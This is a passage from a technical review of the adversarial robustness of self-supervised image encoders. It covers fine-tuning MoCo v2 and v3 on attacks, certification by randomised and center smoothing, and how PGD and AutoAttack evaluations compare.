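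The batch copy's lead over the untargeted copy is harder to interpret, because the batch copy also loses 2.7 more points of clean accuracy. In adversarial training, a stronger attack or a heavier weight on attacked images typically increases robustness and lowers clean accuracy. The batch attack may be a better attack, or it may only have traded more clean accuracy for robustness. Training for ten epochs with one weighting is not enough to tell which. Petrov and Kwiatkowska expect that tuning the weighting, or normalising attacked images separately, would recover some of the lost accuracy.

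### Attacks that stop short of the budget

The attacks in these tests are weaker than a budget of 0.05 suggests. Each one adds random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to every pixel, then moves every pixel by 0.001 per step. A pixel may therefore need 100 steps to reach the most harmful edge of that range. At most a tenth of the pixels can have reached it after 10 steps, and at most half after 50. If every pixel always moved in its harmful direction, the average shift in that direction would be about 0.01 after 10 steps, 0.02 after 25 and 0.04 after 50.

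The five-step targeted attack on the original MoCo v2 got weaker when the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.10, leaving 68.7% of the distance to the target instead of 65.6%. This confirms that the step size was the limit, because a budget of 0.10 allows every perturbation that 0.05 allows, so a well-optimised attack would not get weaker. The larger budget mostly added more random noise at the start.

The overlap risks of 0% therefore come from an attack that used about a fifth of its budget. The longer attacks are more informative, but they had not levelled off either, so the final values are unknown. Between 30 and 50 steps, the universal quantile rose from 9.8% to 75.4% for the targeted copy, from 0.7% to 30.4% for the untargeted copy, and from 0.0% to 3.4% for the batch copy. With a budget of 0.10, the batch copy's quantile rose from 0.4% to 18.4%. The order of the three copies stayed the same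 throughout.

Short attacks can misrank encoders by robustness even when their steps are large enough. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked linear classifiers on 42 frozen encoders with 10 and then 200 PGD steps. They set the step size to a tenth or a quarter of the budget, so ten steps were enough to cross it. One vision transformer still classified 60.1% of its originally correct images correctly after 10 steps, but only 8.4% after 200. A smaller transformer trained with DINO lost only 2.0 points. Across all 42 encoders, the score at 10 steps had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the loss between 10 and 200 steps, so it did not predict which encoders would lose the most.

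A different number from the same short attack did predict the collapse. The margin is the gap between the classifier's score for the correct class and its score for the nearest rival. Huang and colleagues compute

$$\rho = \frac{D_{PGD} - D_{FGSM}}{L}$$

where $D_{PGD}$ and $D_{FGSM}$ are the drops in the margin under ten-step and one-step attacks, and $L$ is the largest drop that the gradient at the clean image predicts. A high $\rho$ means that the iterative attack finds much more damage than a single step, so further steps will probably find more still. Its rank correlation with the later loss was 0.811. The full 200-step evaluation took 41 GPU-hours, against about two for the ten-step one, which makes a cheap warning useful. The formula needs a classifier, so it does not apply directly to the label-free measures, but a comparison of one-step and many-step distances could serve the same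 purpose.

### Impersonation

The impersonation test is the only one of Petrov and Kwiatkowska's attack tests scored by a classifier's errors. They paired images of cats with images of dogs, using only those that a linear probe classified correctly before the attack. They then attacked each image, without using the probe, until its representation approached its partner's, and counted how often the probe assigned it to its partner's class. The table gives this success rate in per cent for MoCo v2 and the transformer MoCo v3. Lower is better.

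| Encoder and attack length | Before | Targeted | Untargeted | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, 3 steps | 34.2 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| MoCo v2, 10 steps | 62.8 | 60.1 | 56.3 | 54.6 |
| MoCo v2, 50 steps | 76.4 | 76.2 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| MoCo v3, 3 steps | 21.0 | 38.3 | 29.7 | 22.7 |
| MoCo v3, 10 steps | 52.4 | 77.5 | 75.1 | 76.0 |
| MoCo v3, 50 steps | 90.2 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 95.4 |

On MoCo v2, fine-tuning halves the success of a three-step attack but barely affects a 50-step one. The targeted copy, which trained on the same kind of attack, gains 0.2 points at 50 steps. The batch copy's lead over the untargeted copy also disappears at 50 steps, where 71.9% of impersonations succeed against the batch copy and 71.8% against the untargeted one. The batch copy's nearest-neighbour accuracy is almost twice as high as the untargeted copy's.

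A stronger attack may explain this. The sample images in the appendix come from an impersonation attack with a budget of 0.10 and steps of 0.01, ten times as large as in the label-free tests. If the success rates come from the same settings, the attack could reach any perturbation within the budget in 20 steps. That budget is about 26/255, three times the usual one, so a fine-tuned encoder should not be expected to resist it fully.

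Petrov and Kwiatkowska add that the successful attacks on the fine-tuned copies of MoCo v2 are easier to see. The perturbation looks like noise in attacks on the original encoder, but in attacks on the fine-tuned copies it sometimes resembles features of the other animal, so a person checking the images might notice it. They support this with sample images and did not test it on people. The added visibility would not help in a system that processes images automatically.

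### MoCo v3

Petrov and Kwiatkowska repeated the experiment on MoCo v3, whose encoder is a small vision transformer. They used the same three types of attack and again trained for ten epochs, with a learning rate ten times that of the original training. The figures are percentages, with a budget of 0.05.

| Measure | Before | Targeted | Untargeted | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 68.6 | 67.9 | 66.5 | 65.3 |
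| Relative quantile, 10 steps | 63.2 | 77.3 | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| Relative quantile, 30 steps | 31.0 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 47.6 |
| Relative quantile, 50 steps | 20.3 | 31.3 | 30.6 | 26.2 |
| Universal quantile, 10 steps | 99.0 | 36.0 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Universal quantile, 50 steps | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Breakaway risk, 25 steps | 0.230 | 0.406 | 0.401 | 0.285 |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy, 25 steps | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
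| Overlap risk, 10 steps | 62.8 | 9.6 | 5.7 | 4.4 |

Clean accuracy falls by at most 3.3 points, compared with 7 to 10 for MoCo v2, but the copies also gain much less robustness. Against ten-step attacks, the batch copy looks best by a wide margin. Against 50-step targeted attacks, the ranking of the three copies reverses and the batch copy is the weakest. Untargeted 50-step attacks move the representations of all three copies about as far as those of the original encoder.

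Fine-tuning also raised breakaway risk for all three copies and made impersonation succeed more often against every copy at every attack length. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the learning rate may still have been too low. That would keep the weights close to the original ones and explain the small gains, but it does not explain why impersonation succeeds more often against a fine-tuned encoder than against the original.

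They also argue that the training objective affects an encoder's robustness more than its architecture does. They cite MAE, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Without adversarial training, MAE had an overlap risk of 19.8%, compared with 62.8% for MoCo v3, and 12.5% of three-step impersonations against MAE succeeded. But the MAE encoder was a large transformer and the MoCo v3 encoder a small one, so size could also account for the difference.

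### Do the images in a batch interact?

A batch attack can differ from an instance-wise one only if changing one image affects the loss of another, as it does in the CLAE attack of Ho and Vasconcelos. In the pseudocode for fine-tuning MoCo v2, the attack receives the attacked views, their clean partner views and MoCo's queue of stored negatives. Perturbing one image changes neither the other images' clean partners nor the queue, so the attack finds essentially the same perturbation for an image whether it processes 192 images at once or one at a time.

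Batch normalisation still links the images in a batch slightly. He and colleagues found that it leaked enough information between them for MoCo to solve its pretext task by a shortcut. They fixed this by shuffling the images among graphics cards before the slower encoder processes them, but they left the order for the main encoder unchanged. If the attack recomputes the normalisation statistics, an attacked image can therefore still shift the mean and standard deviation for the others on its card, which would be 47 images if 192 were split evenly across four cards. This does not make one image a harder negative for another, as a batch attack is meant to do.

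The attack that Petrov and Kwiatkowska call batch-wise therefore has the same structure as the instance-wise attack in RoCL, where Kim and colleagues also raise one view's contrastive loss against a fixed partner and fixed negatives. The two attacks differ mainly in where the negatives come from. So the copy labelled batch-wise is actually the instance-wise contrastive copy needed to separate the effect of the batch from the effect of the contrastive loss, and the experiment lacks a real batch attack.

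Read this way, the MoCo v2 results favour a contrastive attack over a distance attack on the label-free measures. The difference appears smaller on classification. The contrastive and untargeted copies have nearly identical impersonation rates, and in RoCL's test, replacing the contrastive loss with squared error in the attack changed robust accuracy by only 0.15 points.

The MoCo v3 version has no queue, so its negatives come from the current batch and the attacked images can interact. The training loss matches each attacked view to a clean partner and each clean view to an attacked partner. In the second term, each attacked image is a negative for every other image, which a joint attack could exploit. The pseudocode doesn't specify whether the attack raises this term or only the first. MoCo v3 is therefore the only encoder on which Petrov and Kwiatkowska may have run a real batch attack,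 and the batch copy ranked last there under long targeted attacks. If the attack does raise the second term, this result is still only weak evidence against batch attacks, because the fine-tuning as a whole worked poorly on MoCo v3.

### ACL and later comparisons

ACL's results seem to contradict those on MoCo v2. Petrov and Kwiatkowska classify ACL's attack on both views as a batch attack and its attack on one view as instance-wise. Jiang and colleagues found that, after adversarial fine-tuning, the version that attacks both views had about two points less robust accuracy and clean accuracy than the version that attacks one.

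The two experiments compare different things, so they do not conflict. Jiang and colleagues changed the number of attacked views and, with it, whether the encoder sees any clean images in pre-training. Their two designs may not differ in how images interact. Both use SimCLR's loss, which compares each view with all the other views in the batch. If the one-view attack raises that whole loss, the attacked views of different images are negatives for one another in that design too. Jiang and colleagues also measured robustness after labelled adversarial training of the whole network, which hides much of the difference between pre-training methods.

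Authors also use the labels differently. Qi and Shah count CLAE as instance-wise because its attack computes one perturbation for each image, so a reader who sorts results by label would put CLAE on both sides of the comparison.

The closest later comparison is in the paper on TARO, the targeted attack for methods without negatives. Kim and colleagues compared untargeted attacks with attacks on a random target, using a smaller dataset they call CIFAR-5. Training with random targets raised accuracy under PGD from 4.34% to 31.62% for BYOL and from 36.53% to 47.58% for SimSiam, and raised clean accuracy by 8 to 11 points. For MoCo v2, untargeted attacks worked better.

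A plausible explanation is that BYOL and SimSiam have no negatives in the training loss, so only an attack's target can bring another image into training. MoCo's loss pushes every attacked view away from the stored negatives, whichever attack produced it. The TARO paper also compares contrastive methods with methods without negatives, and the contrastive ones are more robust. But that comparison changes the training loss along with the attack, and no experiment there compares a joint attack with a separate one.

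The evidence therefore does not support ranking batch attacks above instance-wise attacks, or below them, as a way to make an encoder robust.

### What a clean test would need

The test needs an encoder whose images serve as each other's negatives, such as SimCLR, and two copies that differ only in the attack:

1. For the joint copy, compute the summed contrastive loss of the attacked batch, and move all the images together to raise it.
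2. For the separate copy, store the clean representations of the batch, and move each image to raise its own loss against them.
3. Train both copies with the same loss, budget, number of steps and starting weights.

The instance-wise attack takes no more computation than the batch attack, because the stored representations do not change and a single backward pass gives the gradient for every image. Training a third copy of the encoder on an untargeted distance attack would show how much the contrastive loss contributes by itself.

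The comparison should also hold clean accuracy constant. In both MoCo experiments, the copies that were more robust to short attacks were less accurate on clean images, so each type of attack needs several runs, with different weights on the attacked images, to produce copies with matching clean accuracy. Robustness should be measured with AutoAttack on a linear probe and with label-free attacks whose steps are large enough to cross the budget.

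Any difference is likely to be small, since an attack like RoCL's already uses every negative. Repeating each run with several random seeds would therefore matter more than testing on many datasets. It would also help to run both attacks with one step and with ten, because a gain that appears only with ten steps would suggest that the images' perturbations are adapting to each other.

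## Certified robustness of adversarially trained encoders

Petrov and Kwiatkowska stopped their attacks on MoCo v2 at 50 steps, while the attacks were still getting stronger, so the robust accuracy they measured may be too high. This can happen with any attack, because it may miss a harmful perturbation. AutoAttack reduces this problem but does not remove it. A certificate avoids it by proving that no perturbation up to a given size changes the output.

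Such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks. In 2019, exact methods could handle only networks with up to about 100,000 activations. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this limit by proving the robustness of a modified classifier, built from the network by adding noise to its input. The proof uses only the network's predictions, so it works for networks of any size.

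### Randomised smoothing

Take any base classifier $f$, such as a linear probe on a frozen encoder. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ changes every input value:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P(f(x + \eta) = c), \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them by sampling:

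1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound $p$ on the candidate's true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p$ exceeds 1/2, return the candidate and the radius $R = \sigma \Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise, abstain.

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $p = 0.90$ it equals 1.28, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is 0.64. For $p = 0.99$ it equals 2.33, and the radius is 1.16. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below the radius changes the smoothed classifier's answer.

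The formula comes from asking how much damage an attacker can do by moving the image, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible base classifier is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation $\delta$. Even for that classifier, the candidate keeps a probability of at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

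With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.90$, the candidate class keeps at least 75% of the votes under a perturbation of length 0.3, and at least half under one of length 0.64. It has been proved that $p$ alone cannot justify a larger radius.

The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier and not the network inside it, so a user has to classify noisy copies of every test image. Prediction takes fewer copies than certification. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, predicting from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image, while certifying took 110 seconds, but with 100 copies the classifier abstained on 12% of the images.

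The base classifier also has to recognise very noisy images. On a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a Euclidean length of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius of 0.64. A network trained only on clean photographs usually fails on such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on labelled noisy images. The table gives their ImageNet results in per cent, with the best noise level for each radius.

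| Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57 | 19 | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44 | 12 | 1.0 |

More noise allows larger radii but lowers clean accuracy, much as a larger budget does in adversarial training.

### Center smoothing

Randomised smoothing takes a vote over classes, but an encoder does not output classes. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead runs the encoder on many noisy copies of an image and takes the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the resulting representations. Outliers have little influence on this centre, whereas a single extreme output can shift an average.

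Suppose a ball of radius $R$ around the clean image's centre contains more than half of the cloud of every input within $\epsilon_1$ of the image. For any attacked image in that range, the smallest ball containing half of its cloud has a radius of at most $R$. The two balls overlap because their shares of the cloud add up to more than the whole. By the triangle inequality, their centres are at most $2R$ apart.

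The shift formula from randomised smoothing gives $R$, the radius of a ball that keeps more than half of the cloud after the input moves by $\epsilon_1$. The ball has to contain a share $\Phi(\epsilon_1/\sigma)$ of the clean image's cloud, which is 84% when $\epsilon_1 = \sigma$ and 98% when $\epsilon_1 = 2\sigma$. Finding the exact smallest ball can be very slow, so Kumar and Goldstein choose the sampled representation with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the bound from $2R$ to $3R$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, if 84% of the noisy representations lie within 0.1 of the centre, then no perturbation of length up to 0.25 moves the smoothed representation by more than about 0.3. Allowing for sampling error makes this bound slightly larger, and the guarantee holds with 99% probability.

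Cosine distance, the natural choice for contrastive encoders, satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a factor of two. The same argument works, but the bound grows to $10R$.

An encoder's publisher can compute this bound without knowing any downstream task, and the owner of a linear classifier can then use it to certify predictions. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length $w$, moving the representation by 0.3 changes the gap between their scores by at most $0.3w$, so a larger lead cannot be reversed. This guarantee applies only if the classifier receives smoothed representations, and Kumar and Goldstein typically used 10,000 noisy copies of the input to compute each one. FARE's bound for zero-shot classification has a similar form, but PGD can only estimate the movement it depends on.

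### Certified results for MoCo v2

Petrov and Kwiatkowska certified the original MoCo v2 and three copies they had fine-tuned for ten epochs on targeted, untargeted and batch attacks. They froze each encoder, trained a new linear probe on ImageNet images with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.25$, and smoothed the resulting classifier with the same noise. For each of 200 test images, they used 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 100,000 to estimate its probability. The table gives the average certified radius over correctly classified images only, and includes the same experiment on MoCo v3.

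| Encoder | Before | Targeted | Untargeted | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 0.563 | 0.730 | 0.752 | 0.776 |
| MoCo v3 | 0.132 | 0.314 | 0.306 | 0.385 |

With $\sigma = 0.25$, a radius of 0.563 means up to about 1.2% of the noisy copies may be misclassified, and a radius of 0.776 means up to about 0.1%. Fine-tuning on attacks therefore made the probe's predictions far more consistent under noise.

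The original MoCo v2 had lower certified accuracy than all three fine-tuned copies at every radius. At a radius of 0.935, certified accuracy was three times as high after fine-tuning. That radius is very close to the largest the test can certify. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image receive the correct class, the lower bound $p$ cannot exceed $0.001^{1/100{,}000}$, or 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed $0.25 \times 3.81 = 0.953$. A single wrong vote lowers it to about 0.935. The threefold gain is therefore in the number of images on which the probe makes at most about one mistake in 100,000 noisy copies, and it gives no information about perturbations larger than 0.953.

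The sample is also only 200 images, so a certified accuracy of 20% has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. Testing all four encoders on the same images makes comparisons between them somewhat more reliable than that figure suggests.

The batch copy has the largest average certified radius but lower certified accuracy than the other two copies at small radii. This is possible because the average includes only correctly classified images. Suppose one classifier gets two images out of ten right, each with a radius of 0.9, and another gets the same two right with the same radius and four more with a radius of 0.3. The second classifier is at least as good at every radius, but its average certified radius is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for the first. The batch copy had the lowest clean accuracy of the three, so part of its lead in average radius may come from misclassifying difficult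 images, which excludes them from the average. Certified accuracy at several radii is a fairer comparison.

The certified radius and the impersonation tests also give conflicting results. AMDIM, which had no adversarial training, has an average radius of 0.683, the highest of the six ordinary self-supervised encoders, yet it was the easiest to fool with a long impersonation attack. Fine-tuning more than doubled MoCo v3's average radius but made impersonation more successful. The impersonation tests attack the bare encoder with large perturbations, whereas the certificate covers a smoothed classifier and perturbations shorter than one.

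Center smoothing ranked the original and fine-tuned encoders in the same order. Petrov and Kwiatkowska expressed the certified radius in representation space as a universal quantile. The fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2 and MoCo v3 both had smaller certified radii than the originals. A smaller radius here means that noise and small perturbations move the representations less.

### Why training on per-pixel attacks helps

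The fine-tuning attacks could change every pixel value by up to 0.05, while the certificate limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. On a 224 by 224 colour image, changing every value by 0.05 gives a length of 19, about 20 times the largest radius that the test could certify, 0.935. A perturbation of length 0.935 spread evenly over the image changes each value by only 0.0024, or 0.6/255. The certificate therefore covers every per-pixel attack up to 0.6/255, but not attacks as large as those used in training.

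The certificate covers perturbations that the training attacks cannot produce. For example, an attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.935 can change a single pixel value by nearly its full range.

A linear approximation helps explain why training against per-pixel attacks still improves robustness to Gaussian noise. Let $w$ be the gradient of the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. An attack that changes each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ can lower the gap by up to $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $w$. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel changes the gap by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma \|w\|_2$, where $\|w\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of $w$. The Euclidean length never exceeds the sum, so reducing the sum limits the effect of noise.

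However, the limit is loose. The vector $w = (3, 4)$ has a sum of 7 and a length of 5. Halving both entries halves both measures, but changing $w$ to $(5, 0)$ lowers the sum to 5 without changing the length. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ also moves the image far outside the region where a linear approximation is accurate.

Another likely reason is that the fine-tuned copies rely more on coarse features, as their accuracy on images without high frequencies suggested. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but photographs have most of their content at low ones, so noise obscures fine detail first. An encoder that depends less on detail should therefore lose less accuracy. Petrov and Kwiatkowska did not test either explanation.

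They also left out the most informative control, a copy of MoCo v2 fine-tuned for ten epochs on Gaussian noise with no attack. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifier on noise, but here only the linear probe was trained on it. The experiment therefore shows that adversarial fine-tuning improves an encoder that has not been prepared for noise, but not that it works better than fine-tuning on noise. The two can also be combined. According to the survey *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), a 2019 method that added adversarial training to Gaussian smoothing had the best certified Euclidean radii of its time.

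### A certificate without labels or noise

A guarantee for per-pixel budgets needs a different kind of proof. Wang and Liu (2022), in *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning*, adapt methods that analyse a network layer by layer. They look for the largest per-pixel budget within which every altered copy $x'$ of an image $x^+$ stays more similar to $x^+$ than to a negative $x^-$. In the example of images on a circle, with image 1 at 0 degrees and image 2 at 60, no perturbation within this budget turns image 1 as far as 30 degrees towards image 2.

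Comparing the two cosine similarities amounts to checking the sign of a single number:

$$\left(\frac{f(x^+)}{\|f(x^+)\|} - \frac{f(x^-)}{\|f(x^-)\|}\right) \cdot f(x') > 0$$

The length of $f(x')$ drops out because it is positive and appears on both sides. The vector in brackets does not depend on $x'$, so it can serve as the weights of one extra linear layer on top of the encoder. The encoder then looks like a two-class classifier, and existing verifiers for classifiers apply. The method runs as follows:

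1. Compute the clean representations of $x^+$ and $x^-$, and from them the weights of the extra layer.
2. Calculate a lower bound on that layer's output over all $x'$ within a given budget.
3. If the bound is positive, the budget is certified. Use binary search to find the largest such budget.

The bound in step 2 replaces each ReLU, the function that turns negative values into zero, with two straight lines that enclose it. If a ReLU's input can lie between −1 and 3, the upper line rises from 0 to 3 over that range, so its value is 0.75 at an input of 0, where the true output is 0. This gap builds up from layer to layer, so a verifier can fail to certify an encoder that is robust.

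Wang and Liu measured this slack on MNIST with two verifiers, CROWN and the slower but tighter β-CROWN. They trained a small network with RoCL at a budget of 0.3, and PGD at the same budget could not make it confuse any of 100 images with its negative. β-CROWN certified 85 of the 100 images, and CROWN certified 3. On CIFAR-10, CROWN took 3.7 seconds for a calculation that took β-CROWN more than 15 minutes.

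On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, encoders trained with stronger attacks had larger certified budgets and higher linear-probe accuracy under labelled attacks. The certified budgets, which are computed without labels, therefore ranked the encoders similarly to the labelled test. For a CIFAR-10 encoder trained at 4.4/255, about 90% of 500 test images had average certified budgets between 0.044 and 0.093, or roughly 11/255 to 24/255.

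Those budgets are misleading, because the certified budgets for the downstream classifier were only about a tenth as large. The gap arises partly because Wang and Liu average over the negatives, whereas an attacker needs only one image that is easy to confuse with the original. Avoiding a typical negative is also easier than avoiding every decision boundary.

They prove, under statistical assumptions about the distances between representations, that the encoder's true robust budget is an upper bound on the classifier's. The verifier computes only a lower bound on the encoder's budget, which guarantees nothing about the classifier's. The certificate can therefore establish that an encoder separates two particular images, but not that a classifier built on it is robust. The networks were also small, with two to four convolutional layers, compared with 50 layers in MoCo v2's encoder. Wang and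 Liu (2023) added a probabilistic version of the certificate in *RVCL*.

### Smoothing a pre-trained encoder

The proof behind randomised smoothing holds for any base classifier, so one can also prepare a public encoder for noise without retraining it. A common approach is to put a denoiser in front of the encoder. A diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise from images, estimates the clean image from each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier labels the estimate. The denoiser and classifier together act as the base classifier, so the certificate applies to the pair.

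This approach works well for small radii but less well for large ones, which need heavy noise that removes much of the image. It also runs a large generative model on every noisy copy. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, build the denoising into the encoder instead. Their contrastive pre-training treats versions of one image at neighbouring noise levels as positives, so the encoder learns to represent them similarly. After fine-tuning, it classifies a noisy image in a single pass. On ImageNet, they report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than diffusion-based methods, and up to 11.6% higher at the larger radii, with about 1/85 of the computation at inference.

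Their method uses random noise in place of RoCL's attacks, so the encoder is never trained on worst-case perturbations. This suits a certificate that depends on the share of noisy copies assigned the right class. Their published comparison is with diffusion-based smoothing, so it doesn't show how an adversarially fine-tuned encoder would rank. The MoCo v2 results can't show this at large radii either, because no radius above 0.953 can be certified at the noise level they used.

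*RUSH* (2022) combines smoothing with ordinary contrastive pre-training, on the grounds that contrastive learning already makes an encoder smooth by giving similar images similar representations. This holds for the random views seen in training but not for worst-case changes, since SimCLR's accuracy against PGD is under 1%. Smoothing relies on a weaker condition, that the encoder is right on most random copies of an image. The gains reported for *RUSH* are against attacks, so they do not establish a certified radius.

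Encoders that work with captions, such as CLIP, are harder to certify because each new set of class names creates a new classifier, which in principle needs its own 100,000 noisy copies per image. Open Vocabulary Certification, a method by Hegde and co-authors, makes this much faster by treating a classifier with a new caption as a slightly altered version of classifiers that already have certificates.

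None of these methods comes close to certifying the per-pixel budgets common in adversarial training. On a 224 by 224 colour image, certifying a budget of 8/255 requires a Euclidean radius of about 12, and even 2/255 requires 3.04. At a radius of 3, Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of ImageNet images. FARE's encoder, trained at 2/255 without labels, classified 46.1% correctly under attack at that budget. The networks differ too much for a direct comparison, and a stronger attack could lower the 46.1% but not the certified 12%.

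## Robustness under stronger attacks and on new tasks

The evidence that adversarially trained encoders are robust to a per-pixel budget of 8/255 comes from testing them against attacks, because there are no certificates for that budget. The measured robustness depends on how strong the attack is, how the user trains a classifier on the encoder, and how much the new images resemble those the encoder was trained on.

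### PGD against AutoAttack

In their ProFeAT paper, Addepalli and colleagues compiled results for ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10. They froze each encoder and trained a linear probe on clean images. They did the same for the supervised TRADES network, replacing its final layer with the probe. The table gives accuracy in per cent at 8/255, with the gap between the two attacks in the last column.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Gap |
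|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 79.90 | 39.54 | 23.38 | 16.16 |
| ACL | 77.88 | 42.87 | 39.13 | 3.74 |
| AdvCL | 80.85 | 50.45 | 42.57 | 7.88 |
| DYNACL++ | 79.81 | not reported | 46.46 | |
| DeACL | 80.05 | 52.97 | 48.15 | 4.82 |
| ProFeAT | 81.68 | 49.55 | 47.02 | 2.53 |
| TRADES, supervised | 83.74 | 49.35 | 47.60 | 1.75 |

The attack used for evaluation affects both the ranking of the methods and the gaps between them. AdvCL is about one point more robust than TRADES under PGD but five points less robust under AutoAttack. RoCL trails ACL by three points under PGD and by almost 16 under AutoAttack.

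Of the 10,000 test images, RoCL's encoder classifies 3,954 correctly under PGD but only 2,338 under AutoAttack. So for at least 1,616 images, a harmful perturbation exists within the budget that 20 steps of PGD did not find. Researchers call this gradient masking when it happens because the gradients do not lead the attack to the perturbation. The loss may be so uneven around an image that PGD stops at a minor peak. Or, as the classifier becomes certain of its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss may shrink so close to zero that rounding errors decide its sign. AutoAttack is less prone to these failures, partly because it includes a loss whose gradient does not shrink in this way.

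Running PGD for longer is not a substitute for testing against stronger attacks. When Kim and colleagues raised the number of steps from 20 to 100, RoCL's robust accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

A small gap is a good sign, but it isn't enough to rank the methods. Addepalli and colleagues claim that ProFeAT has less gradient masking than every baseline in every setting, but TRADES has a smaller gap in the table. On CIFAR-100 with a larger network, the gap is 5.15 points for ProFeAT and 2.84 for DYNACL++.

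Differences of a few points between rows may also be unreliable. The figures for most of the older methods come from the DeACL paper, and only the DeACL and ProFeAT figures are averages over three runs. Published AutoAttack scores for RoCL range from the 23.38% in this table to the 40.8% that Gupta and colleagues measured. That gap is larger than the one between ACL and the best method in the table.

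### Larger networks and newer scores

With the larger WideResNet-34-10, ProFeAT passes supervised TRADES. The table gives accuracy in per cent, again with a linear probe.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DYNACL++ | 80.97 | 52.60 | 48.28 | 23.42 | 45.50 | 20.58 |
| DeACL | 83.83 | 52.92 | 57.09 | 32.66 | 48.85 | 23.82 |
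| ProFeAT | 87.62 | 61.08 | 54.50 | 31.96 | 51.95 | 26.81 |
| TRADES, supervised | 85.50 | 59.87 | 54.29 | 28.86 | 51.59 | 25.72 |

On CIFAR-10, ProFeAT leads TRADES by about two points in clean accuracy but by only 0.36 points under AutoAttack. ProFeAT's AutoAttack accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.19 across three runs, and TRADES has no repeated runs, so the two are about equally robust on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, ProFeAT leads by more than a point on both measures. DeACL beats TRADES under PGD by 2.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 on CIFAR-100, but loses to it under AutoAttack by 2.7 and 1.9 points.

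Size alone does not guarantee robustness. ProFeAT's vision transformer has almost twice as many parameters as the WideResNet and learned from a teacher trained on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-100 it reached 65.08% clean accuracy and only 21.52% under AutoAttack.

3SAT (2025) has the strongest newer result for a frozen ResNet-18. Under AutoAttack, it reaches 49.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 28.04% on CIFAR-100, compared with 47.60% and 23.14% for TRADES, which trains the same architecture with labels. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also five points higher than that of TRADES. If other groups reproduce these numbers, labels no longer give an advantage on these two datasets.

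The fast multi-crop method in the recent paper *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* scored 55.97% under PGD at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 33.34% at 8/255. Using fixed-size patches instead of varying the crop size lowered the score at 8/255 to 21.53% for the same training time.

A larger perturbation budget also makes an attack stronger. Xing and colleagues added two penalties when fine-tuning CLIP at a budget of 1/255. These helped at that budget, but at 4/255 they raised average robust accuracy only from 5.87% to 5.93%. Xing and colleagues suggest that the encoder may have overfitted to the strength of the training attack. PMG-AFT, an earlier method, reached only 4.00% at 4/255, so the problem is not specific to their method.

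### How the final step decides the result

Users of a pre-trained encoder can train either a linear probe or the whole network, on clean or attacked images. This choice can matter more than the pre-training method. Under PGD, for example, ACL leads SimCLR by about 30 points with a clean probe but by less than three after adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network.

Addepalli and colleagues prefer the clean probe for comparing encoders because fine-tuning changes the weights so much that the result depends on how long it runs, its learning rate and how heavily it weights robustness. Fan and colleagues prefer it because adversarial fine-tuning updates every weight, which gives up much of the convenience of a robust encoder. Adversarial fine-tuning is still a sensible choice for someone who has labels and enough computing power and wants the most robust system.

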